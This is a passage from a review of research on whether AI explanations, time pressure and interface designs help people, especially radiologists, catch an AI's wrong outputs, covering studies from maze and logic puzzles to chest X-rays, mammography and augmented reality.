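On the logic questions, AI-written explanations helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. Persuasion can't explain this result, because it would have led people to catch fewer errors.

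The visual puzzles showed the opposite pattern. People with written explanations found the right answer in only 16.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the lowest rate of any form of support. The explanations may have persuaded people to accept wrong answers, though the differences between forms of support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). A language model also supplied the answers in the written-explanation condition, while a specialised puzzle-solving program supplied those in the heatmap and probability conditions. The language model's wrong answers may have been more plausible even without explanations.

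The effort needed to check an explanation may explain the contrast between tasks. Readers can compare a written argument with the text of a logic question and notice where a step doesn't follow. To check a written description of a visual pattern, they have to match it to the shapes on the screen, much as with the written directions in the maze experiment. But the effort of checking doesn't explain why explanations by human experts helped much less than the AI's, since readers could have compared those with the text too.

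### Which format helps with medical images

Medical studies suggest that doctors respond differently to different types of explanation, but they provide less evidence about whether explanations help doctors catch AI errors. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024). The experiment compared local explanations, which mark the features of the patient's own image that influenced the AI, with global ones, which show typical examples of a disease. Radiologists who received local explanations were more accurate and more willing to accept the AI's advice, but were largely unaware of the explanations' influence on them.

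Since these radiologists also accepted advice more readily, their gain in accuracy doesn't show that they caught more errors. Persuasion could explain the result if a mark on the patient's own film is more convincing than an example from someone else's. Ease of checking could also explain it, since a mark on the film is easier to check than a comparison between two patients.

Research outside medicine has produced the opposite ranking. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, explanations based on individual features did not improve decisions and increased overreliance. Explanations that showed similar examples led to better decisions, and people who saw them did better with the AI than either the people or the AI did alone. The study used the same non-visual biography task as Zhang and Buchner's experiment, so it doesn't show which format works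 better for X-rays.

Kraft and colleagues also describe a study by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experienced ones gained no significant benefit. According to its title, non-experts benefited from "correct" advice on X-rays. An inexperienced reader has more to gain from a mark pointing to a real abnormality, but this finding doesn't show how a false mark would affect them.

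Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, compared more formats. The 33 participants were mostly doctors, though only about four were radiologists and about five were medical students. They saw AI diagnoses of chest X-rays with heatmaps, boxes, written reports, chatbot conversations or combinations of these. They rated each format from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including:

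| Format | Easy to understand | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Doctors preferred a box with a written report, which is close to how they communicate with each other. They rated heatmaps lower than no explanation. These ratings measure perceived understanding and usefulness, not performance.

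For each format, participants also judged one right and one wrong AI diagnosis. Across all formats, they trusted the wrong ones half the time. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. But even with the favourite combination of a box and a report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. If these percentages cover both the right and the wrong AI diagnosis, someone who accepted every AI diagnosis would have done about as well.

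The comparison cannot show which format exposes errors best, because Wagner and Schlippe do not separate each format's results into cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. With only two diagnoses per format, an unusually difficult X-ray could also make a format look worse than it is.

A sample explanation in the paper shows how a written report could make some errors easy to catch. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the report beneath it describes a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) and lungs that are "otherwise clear". A doctor could notice this mismatch without looking at the film, but there would be no mismatch to notice if the diagnosis and the report agreed on the wrong disease.

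In Kraft and colleagues' own study, eight professionals marked brief awakenings on charts of patients' brain activity and other signals during sleep. When they used an AI to review their work afterwards, explanations improved their median performance by about 30% over the same AI without them. The explanations highlighted influential parts of the signals and showed the AI's confidence. Reviewing took longer with explanations.

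This is stronger evidence than ratings because professionals did their normal task. But the researchers scored the results against the same clinical standard used to train the AI. The professionals could therefore have scored better by accepting more of the AI's marks, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

### Where the accounts succeed and fail

Neither account fits all the results:

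| Finding | Cost of checking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted paths reduced the following of wrong suggestions in hard mazes | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| Written maze directions made no difference | Explains it | Does not explain it, because they should have increased following |
| A larger bonus reduced overreliance in mazes | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| Heatmaps had no significant effect on noisy photos, whether the AI was right or wrong | Explains it if heatmaps rarely exposed errors | Does not explain it |
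| Causal explanations of building damage helped when the AI was wrong | Explains it if people could check the cause in the photo | Does not explain it |
| The same explanations led to false reasons when the AI was right about the damage but wrong about its location | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Written explanations of car prices increased the following of right verdicts but did not help people catch wrong ones | Explains only the failure to catch errors | Explains the increase |
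| Visible agreement increased the following of right and wrong car verdicts | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Neutral text increased the following of right and wrong predictions, but more persuasive text added nothing (non-visual) | Does not explain it | Explains only the increase |
| AI-written explanations helped with both right and wrong answers to logic questions (non-visual) | Explains it if readers could check the arguments | Does not explain it |

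The account based on checking effort better fits the cases where explanations reduced errors, partly because the maze experiments were designed to test it. Its weakness is that researchers can call an explanation "easy to check" just because it worked. They could avoid this by measuring how long people take to verify an explanation before testing how it affects reliance.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on partial explanations, which leave part of the reasoning for the user to complete. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a diagram. In the other, which was non-visual, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in both. This is hard to reconcile with even a careful version of the view that explanations help by making AI answers easier to check, because a missing step makes an explanation harder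 to check. Perhaps the missing step made people start working on the problem, and checking the rest then took little effort.

An explanation can also expose some errors while making others more convincing, and an average would hide both effects. Suppose people follow 60% of wrong outputs without explanations. With explanations, they see an obvious flaw in a fifth of the wrong outputs and reject all of those, but they follow 70% of the rest. Overall, they now follow 56% of the wrong outputs, and a small study would probably report no effect. A radiology department would want to know about the other four fifths, because its staff would be more likely to accept those errors than before. To find them, a study would have to sort the AI's wrong outputs in advance by whether the explanation revealed the mistake, and report how often people followed each kind.

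## Explanations read under time pressure

Most of the experiments on explanations let people take their time, while those on deadlines mostly showed the AI's answer without an explanation. To learn how explanations and time pressure combine, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment.

### What a deadline could do to an explanation

Suppose a radiologist needs 20 seconds to judge a film alone. A box around the suspected nodule lets her check the AI's answer in 4 seconds. A paragraph describing the same nodule takes 12 seconds to read and another 4 to compare with the film. With 30 seconds per film, she can check the AI by judging the film herself, using the box, or reading the paragraph. With 10 seconds, she can check it only if she has the box. With 2 seconds, she can't check it and can see only that the AI gave a reason.

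If explanations work by making the AI's answers quicker to check, they should help most when the deadline is too short to check an answer without an explanation but long enough to check it with one. If they work by persuasion, a deadline should make them more harmful, because people can be reassured by a reason they have no time to examine.

Written explanations are the most likely to go unread. Domain experts who tried a simulation in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* said extreme time pressure had kept them from processing the explanations. One complained about the amount of text and suggested a visual form instead. Another felt he could ignore the explanation because he assumed the AI was acting on behalf of human doctors. The experts still rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.38 out of 5 on average.

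An explanation may also speed up agreement more than disagreement. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians who agreed with a tool's recommendation took a median of 38 seconds per case with an explanation and 48 without. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, though that difference could be due to chance. The cases with explanations came last, so practice may explain some of the faster agreement. If these times are typical, a 70-second limit would give clinicians enough time to disagree without an explanation but not with one.

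The chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, marks on the patient's own film and typical examples of a disease. The results suggest that people may not use the time a quicker explanation saves to check the AI's advice. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, doctors who saw the marks spent less time considering the advice and trusted it sooner, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was right, their accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 85.3% for doctors who saw the examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, so there was no sign that the marks helped doctors catch errors.

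However, checking doesn't have to take long. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Half could open a card that named a region of the film to inspect and the signs to look for there. When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card looked at the film for about 0.86 seconds longer and moved their gaze between the film and the AI's answer more often. Most deadlines would allow an extra second, but this figure doesn't include the time people spent on the card.

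None of these studies compared people with and without a deadline. People may also skip explanations when nobody is hurrying them, in which case a deadline can't reduce their reading much. In an online experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants often spent little time on the explanation, and about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

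### The one experiment on images

The only known experiment that varies both a deadline and an explanation on images is a master's thesis from the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria. *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (Greinecker, 2025) used *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, crowded drawings in which people look for one small figure, as a stand-in for complex medical images. The 239 online participants saw easy and difficult drawings with an AI suggestion about whether Waldo was visible, and had a time limit for half of their decisions.

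Sixty participants saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw the AI's confidence (60 participants), marks on the drawing (60), or both (59). The marks imitated those produced by LIME, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output.

Under the time limit, people gave fewer correct answers and felt less confident, but they followed and trusted the AI more. The marks also made people follow and trust the AI more, and made them answer faster, but did not increase the number of correct answers.

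The marks increased compliance mainly when Waldo was in the drawing, both with correct suggestions that he was present and with wrong suggestions that he was absent. Participants followed more correct suggestions but also more wrong ones, which may be why compliance rose without any gain in accuracy.

People accepted more of the false "not visible" suggestions when they saw marks, even though no mark can prove that Waldo is absent from the rest of a drawing. This is consistent with the persuasion account. Greinecker warns that a doctor might likewise accept a wrong suggestion that a patient has no tumour.

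Greinecker reports the effects of the deadline and of the marks separately, so it is unclear whether the deadline changed how much the marks increased compliance. The marks were also mock-ups, and a real program might mark less convincing places. People searching for a cartoon figure lack a radiologist's knowledge of what a target looks like and where it tends to appear.

Other image experiments involved both time pressure and explanations but can't separate their effects. Rosbach and colleagues varied the deadline for pathologists but showed everyone example cells. In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, pathology trainees had an hour to diagnose 100 slides in the morning and unlimited time in the afternoon. Because the timed session always came first, differences between the sessions may reflect their order. Trainees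 with AI help also saw a heatmap and a probability score together, so any benefit could have come from either.

In the Milan mammography study, about one in five of the altered AI suggestions still misled radiologists when heatmaps were available. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers list time pressure as one possible reason, along with misread heatmaps and too much weight on the AI's confidence. To distinguish between these reasons, an experiment would have to vary how much time radiologists have.

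### Logic puzzles with a clock

Larger experiments without images provide indirect evidence. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, and people could check this against the rules.

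In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After one timed block, people kept working quickly even when the timer was gone. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore assigned each of 316 people to work either with a timer throughout or without one. The timer recommended 60 seconds per puzzle but did not cut anyone off. A best answer scored 1 and a second-best answer 0.5:

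| Help | Average score, without and with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Wrong or second-best recommendations followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| AI shown from the start | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| AI shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Without a timer, it made little difference when people saw the AI's recommendation. With a timer, people spent 14 fewer seconds per puzzle and scored about the same when they saw it from the start, but they followed more of the flawed recommendations. Whether to show the recommendation from the start under a deadline therefore depends on whether an employer cares more about speed or about catching the AI's mistakes.

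The timer made people follow flawed AI recommendations more often, by 18 percentage points when they saw the recommendation before answering and by 8 points when they answered first. Only the 18-point increase was clearly more than chance. However, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two increases runs from −7 to 27 points, so these results don't establish that answering first protects people from the effect of the deadline. In another group, where people were randomly given the recommendation before answering, after answering or not at all on each puzzle, the rate of following flawed recommendations fell from 50% to 44% with the timer.

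People under time pressure followed flawed advice more often, even when they could verify the explanation. This may be partly because verifying the explanation did not expose every flaw. One alien's symptoms justified either tranquillisers or vitamins, but tranquillisers were better because they treated more of them. If the AI had recommended vitamins, every step of its reasoning would have been valid. People would have had to look for a better medicine themselves to discover the flaw, and a timer leaves less time for that. A radiologist has the same difficulty when software correctly boxes one nodule but misses another.

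The best form of help also depended on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed flawed recommendations, a habit that stayed fairly stable through the session. On hard puzzles with the timer, people who often followed flawed recommendations scored 55% when they saw the AI's recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the recommendation first. This was an exploratory analysis of the group who received mixed kinds of help, so each half probably contained fewer than 25 people.

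All participants who saw a recommendation also saw its explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the timer would have done more or less harm without explanations. Swaroop and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Hotel reviews and a threatened bonus

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the explanation. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people judge correctly about 55% of the time on their own. One group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw the words that had influenced it, and a third saw a written justification from ChatGPT. Everyone judged 24 reviews, each one before and after seeing the AI's answer, which was right half the time.

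All participants worked under three kinds of pressure. In one set of eight reviews, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

Without extra pressure, people who saw the AI's written justifications switched to its correct answers more often than people who saw only its answers, and also kept more of their own correct answers. Under the time limit, both rates fell significantly among people who saw justifications. This means that they had become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith attribute the fall to people relying more on the AI, but greater willingness to accept advice alone would have made people switch to correct answers more often.

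This fits the prediction that a deadline removes the benefit of an explanation that takes time to read. But lack of time can't be the whole reason, because the threat of losing money also reduced the benefit of the written justifications, even though people under that threat spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. With highlighted words, however, the threat made people more likely to switch to correct advice without making them give up more of their own correct answers, while the time limit made them less likely to do either.

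Participants had 30 seconds for each timed review but spent only about 20. Without a timer, they took about 30. The visible clock made them hurry more than they needed to. One participant admitted to simply going with the AI's answer on the timed reviews.

These patterns are less certain than they look. Each person judged only eight reviews under each kind of pressure, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Someone who is right about half the time alone would first answer only two of those four correctly, leaving just two answers that the AI's wrong advice could change. ChatGPT also wrote its justifications without information about how the classifier had reached its answers, and could have justified either answer.

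### Explanations that help without offsetting the deadline

Outside Greinecker's thesis, the experiment closest to an image task is in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, which used a map display. People had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and the display showed either a little or a lot about the reasoning behind the advice. They judged the advice more accurately with the fuller display and less accurately with the 12-second limit, but the fuller display did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

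The information was still useful at twelve seconds, but it did not make up for the lost time. The result also provides little evidence about catching errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) notes that in this experiment the fuller display helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people decided whether job applicants' résumés met a list of criteria, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's advice made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose from 73.7% to 74.4% in an experiment with a 60-second limit and from 72.8% to 73.6% in another without one. The limit may have been too generous to matter, since people without advice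 were 70.6% accurate with it and 72.7% accurate without it.

A heavy workload can make people check an AI less, even when they use its explanations as much as before. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), 30 people managed several tasks in a drone simulation. When the workload rose, they relied more on the AI's alerts and verified fewer of them, although many were false. The workload had no significant effect on how often they used the explanations. Counting how often staff open an explanation would therefore be a poor way to tell whether they still check the AI.

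### What people can take in at a glance

Some explanations take far less than a second to read. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that explains an image classifier's answer with a simple line drawing. To explain why the classifier called a face angry, for example, the program might draw the lowered eyebrows and tight lips.

The researchers showed 176 people either a photo of a face or one of several kinds of explanation without the photo, for between 33 and 167 milliseconds. Participants then chose which of six expressions it conveyed and picked out the facial movements they had seen. In a pilot test with times up to half a second, results stopped improving at about 167 milliseconds.

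After a 33-millisecond view, people identified the AI's answer more often from the sketches than from the original photos, perhaps because the photos contained too much detail. With slightly longer views, they recalled more of the relevant facial movements from the sketches than from any other explanation. Heatmaps shown alone did worst, and longer viewing did not help people identify the AI's answer from them. Heatmaps laid over the photo worked better, but people still recalled fewer facial movements from them than from the sketches.

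The experiment limited how long people could look but not how long they could think. It also did not test whether they could spot the AI's errors, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants scored a point for naming the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The program adjusts each sketch to resemble both the photo and the AI's answer. If the AI mistakes a neutral face for an angry one, the sketch may look angrier than the face. Someone who glanced at the sketch would quickly understand the AI's answer but might find it harder to notice that the answer was wrong.

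People are also unusually familiar with faces. When the researchers tried the sketches on skin lesions, with ten people who had no clinical training, one said the lines took time to understand. They did not run the rapid test on lesions because people would first have needed substantial training in the signs of melanoma. A dermatologist might still read such sketches quickly.

### An experiment that could settle the question

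An experiment on chest X-rays could compare an AI's answer alone, the answer with an outline around the suspected finding, and the answer with a written description of the same finding. The outline and the description would contain the same information, so a difference in results between them under a deadline would reflect how quickly people could use each one.

Half of the participants would work only with a deadline and half only without one, because Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried habits persist. The researchers would need a pilot test to confirm that the deadline lowers unaided accuracy. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), people who saw each image for only one second classified the images about as accurately as people in an earlier study with no time limit. A deadline like that could not reveal much about explanations. Closing the image when time runs out, without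 showing a countdown, would help separate the effects of too little time from those of the urge to rush.

Participants would record a first judgement, then see the AI output and answer again, with a separate time limit for each stage. The researchers could then use the two-part measure of reliance. Since answering first can itself change behaviour, another group should see the AI output from the start. A third group would answer twice without any AI, to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

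The AI would have to make enough errors to study, including false alarms and missed findings. Before the experiment, specialists would sort these errors by whether the explanation exposed them. Missed nodules need particular attention, because marks led Greinecker's participants to accept more wrong answers in which the AI had missed a nodule.

For each explanation, the main result would be how much it changes overreliance with a deadline, minus how much it changes overreliance without one:

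(*O*<sub>deadline, explained</sub> − *O*<sub>deadline, bare</sub>) − (*O*<sub>untimed, explained</sub> − *O*<sub>untimed, bare</sub>)

Here *O* is the share of wrong AI outputs that people follow. Suppose an outline lowers it from 50% to 35% without a deadline, but only from 65% to 60% with one. The difference is −5 − (−15) = 10 percentage points, so the deadline removed two thirds of the outline's benefit. A negative result would mean that the outline helped more when people were hurried. Researchers would need to repeat the calculation for correct AI outputs to detect any rise in underreliance.

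Such a difference between differences is hard to measure. If people follow about half of the wrong outputs, detecting a 10-point difference of this kind with 80% probability takes about 785 judgements of wrong outputs in each of the four combinations of outline and time condition. That is four times as many as are needed to detect a 10-point effect of the outline averaged over both time conditions. If each person judged ten wrong outputs, the study would need more than 300 people, and more still if it also tested the written description. It would need fewer if each person read some films with explanations and some without.

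A separate test would measure understanding. After the main task, with no deadline and no explanations on the screen, participants would predict the AI's output on new films and say where they expected it to fail. The researchers would calculate a separate score for the films that the AI gets wrong. The outline might help hurried readers reject a false mark without teaching them when the software fails. Unhurried readers might learn the software's weaknesses from the written description but still accept its next wrong answer.

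## Designing the screen so that people check

Besides adding an explanation, a designer can change when the AI output appears, how certain it looks and where it sits on the screen. A design improves oversight if it leads people to follow fewer wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones, in the time they have.

### Answering before the AI output appears

The judgement-first procedure makes people examine the image before the AI's output can influence them. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who answered first reported 65% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. Nearly all of this gap came from findings that the lead radiologist had classed as non-critical (65% compared with 76%). For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 65% and 67%.

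One explanation the researchers offer is that radiologists put more effort into critical findings whatever the AI showed. If so, answering first mainly protects against inattention and does little for a reader who is already careful.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI output may also make them less responsive to a warning. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the flags from the start would have asked a colleague for a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who answered first. These rates are uncertain because some participants never asked for a second opinion. But the judgement-first group also seldom revised an answer and often spent little time on the AI output, which suggests that they considered their answers final.

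The screen may have weakened the procedure by starting every finding at "No", which let radiologists reveal the AI output without considering most of the 33 findings. Requiring them to select an answer for each finding would prevent this but take a long time. A more practical version might require an answer to only one question, such as whether the patient needs a follow-up scan.

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice sometimes abandon a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people without medical expertise looked at 20 pairs of meal photos and chose which meal would better suit someone with type 2 diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's choice. When the AI contradicted their first answer, participants abandoned 94 of 203 correct answers (46%) and corrected 200 of 481 wrong ones (42%). They therefore accepted bad advice at at least as high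 a rate as good advice. Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, seldom deferred to the AI. They were experts judging familiar images, while the people choosing meals may have had little confidence in their first answers. But expertise doesn't always prevent deference, because answering first also did little to protect the breast radiologists in the Milan study.

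Under a deadline, answering before seeing the AI's advice makes sense only if people have time for a proper first look. Answering first took hurried people longer in the medicine puzzles described earlier. A rushed first answer may be only a guess, which gives people little basis for judging that advice.

### Delaying or withholding the output

Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an AI output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced the idea to research on AI advice. In its experiment, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photos.

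Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a warning when the AI was unsure. Others worked with one of three forcing designs. They had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Across these designs, the results for identifying the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
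|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, photos the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

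Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, which suggests that it also made people reject some good advice. By a rough calculation from the table, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, and the same rates applied to an AI that was right on 95 of 100 photos, forcing would gain about one correct answer on the five photos the AI got wrong and lose about five on the other 95. An employer might still accept this if the AI's errors did far more harm than the extra human ones.

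A fixed delay is the least suitable of these designs for hurried work. A 30-second delay on each of 40 films adds up to 20 minutes, though readers can use that time to examine the films. Releasing the output as soon as the reader has answered would be more sensible. A button takes almost no time to use, but a hurried reader can press it before looking at the image. The experiment did not test any of the designs under a deadline.

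A system can also show its output only when it contradicts the person's answer. This spares people from reading outputs that agree with them, but in the face-matching study by Kokje and colleagues, this design reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. Users will also learn that no output means the system agrees, so the display may still reassure them when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

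A more drastic option is to withhold the AI's output from the person. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Suppose the odds of a tumour start out even, and the radiologist's reading raises them to 4 to 1. If an independent AI reading of equal strength agreed, the odds would rise to 16 to 1. But if the AI's reading was based only on the same misleading shadow, the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

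Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a person or the AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. Hiding the AI's output saves reading time and prevents anchoring, so this design would work under a deadline. But people can't learn from the AI on the cases they read alone, and nobody checks the cases left to the AI.

### Adding confidence scores and questions

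Chen and colleagues also tested six additions to the AI's choice of meal. After seeing that choice, each participant saw one addition and could answer again. Two were explanations, one in text and one that labelled the foods in the photos. The other four were:

- the AI's confidence, with an estimate of the person's own chance of being right
- a request that people rate their own confidence and the AI's
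- questions about how each meal would affect blood sugar
- a chart of how often the person and the AI had been right so far

Accuracy improved significantly among the 18 people who saw the two confidence figures (*p* = 0.004). This is the study's most consistently reported result, because the paper labels the other additions differently in its text and tables. For example, according to the text, the questions significantly lowered trust, but the table lists the same numbers under the performance chart.

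Even the result for confidence figures is only suggestive. Every group saw something extra before answering a third time, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the figures from the benefit of another look. Asking people to estimate the AI's confidence themselves did not significantly improve accuracy.

One participant became suspicious after noticing that the AI had detected pizza on a plate that had none. Showing what the AI detects in an image can reveal errors that a recommendation alone would not. A confidence figure does not reveal such an error if the AI assigns high confidence to the wrong detection.

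### Showing when the AI is unsure

An uncertainty display shows people where checking is most likely to find errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 images and marks 200 images as uncertain, including 42 of those errors. A reader with time to check only 200 images should choose the marked ones. The design is therefore promising under a deadline, provided the AI marks most of its difficult cases. But readers may stop checking the other 800 images, which contain eight errors that the system has presented as reliable.

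At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a mammography system of this kind. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports that the system sorts cases into three zones: reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and cases where radiologists are advised to use their own judgement.

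| | Uncertainty system | Standard AI | Reading without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 94.6% | 71.1% | 66.4% |

Negative predictive value is the share of cases called clear that really are clear. Specificity did not differ significantly between AI-assisted and unassisted reading. The article's summary gives the system's sensitivity as 93%, but either figure is far above the others.

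The comparison with unassisted reading implies that radiologists took part, and Bahl called for larger reader studies. But Hall's report does not give the number of readers or the results for cases where the AI was wrong. The report therefore supports the claim that the system improved cancer detection, but it doesn't show whether readers caught more of the AI's errors or received better advice.

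Cancer must also have been far more common in these cases than in ordinary screening, because about a third of the mammograms called clear without AI contained a cancer (a negative predictive value of 66.4%). In a screening programme, so few women have cancer that even a mediocre reader's negative predictive value is close to 100%. It could not rise by 28 percentage points there, although the improvement in sensitivity might still occur.

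Other evidence on uncertainty displays is mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, a warning when the AI was unsure did not lead to significantly better results than an explanation without a warning. Showing probabilities looked more promising in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, but that comparison involved two different AI systems.

### Scoring the AI's explanation

A fluent explanation can describe things that are not in the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that was asked what time of day a photo showed. It answered "noon" and mentioned a clock and shadows, but the correct answer was "afternoon". The AI had described the shadows wrongly and had not said what time the clock showed.

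The researchers calculated two scores to expose such weaknesses. For visual fidelity, one language model turns the explanation into yes/no questions, and a second model answers them using the image. The score is the share of details that the second model confirms. The explanation for the photo with the clock scored 0.50.

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers. A program estimates how strongly the explanation supports each one, after removing any words that give the answer away:

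contrastiveness = support for the AI's answer / total support for all answers

The explanation strongly supported noon, with a score of 0.98, but it also supported afternoon, with a score of 0.72. It scored very little for morning or dawn, so its contrastiveness was about 0.57. Multiplying contrastiveness by the other quality score gives an overall quality of about 0.29.

In the main experiment, online participants judged whether an AI's answers about everyday photos were correct. They saw the question, answer and explanation but not the photo, as a blind user of such a system might. Adding the combined score to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right ones 5.3 points less often, so the score helped them tell the two apart.

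People did about as well when the researchers called the score by the general term "AI confidence" as when they used its proper name. Performance depended more on how closely the scores matched the AI's actual accuracy, so a hospital could not make a poor score useful by relabeling it.

These figures leave out judgements that participants marked "unsure". A more serious limitation for image analysis is that participants couldn't see the photos. A radiologist can check a reported shadow in the image, so they may gain less from the score, or they may use it as a reason not to look. The score could also fail when both AI models misread the same shadow.

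A single number is quick to read, so it could suit hurried work better than a long explanation. For someone who can see the image, a list of the details the second AI could not confirm might be more useful, because it shows where to look. In the experiment, descriptions of visual fidelity worked at least as well as numbers, but descriptions of contrastiveness worked less well.

### Putting AI cues inside the scene

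Designers often draw AI outputs directly on an image so that people don't have to look back and forth. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of their surroundings. They found that cues inside the scene made people worse at judging the AI's advice, the opposite of what they expected.

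Thirty-two people wore headsets in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to choose which of four imaginary coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest. Walking took one second per metre and queueing took 15 seconds per person, so a machine 40 metres away with one person waiting would take 55 seconds, and one 10 metres away with four people waiting would take 70.

In one condition, participants saw the machines and queues through the walls, at their real locations. In the other, they saw them on a flat map. The AI recommended the best machine in five of every eight trials and a worse one in the other three. The researchers gave one point for the best choice, half a point for either of the two middling ones and none for the worst:

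| | See-through view | Separate map |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Median score with AI | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Overreliance, trials out of 8 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Underreliance, trials out of 8 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Average time with AI | 13.0 s | 12.1 s |

People accepted nearly half of the poor recommendations with the see-through view, compared with about a quarter with the map. They also rejected good recommendations more often, so the view seems to have made it harder to tell good recommendations from bad.

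The see-through view made the task harder. Figures in a queue were hard to count because they overlapped, and a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the walk to it was long. Accepting every AI recommendation would have scored 0.75, which is higher than people scored with the see-through view but lower than they scored with the map. People using the see-through view therefore had good reason to rely on the AI.

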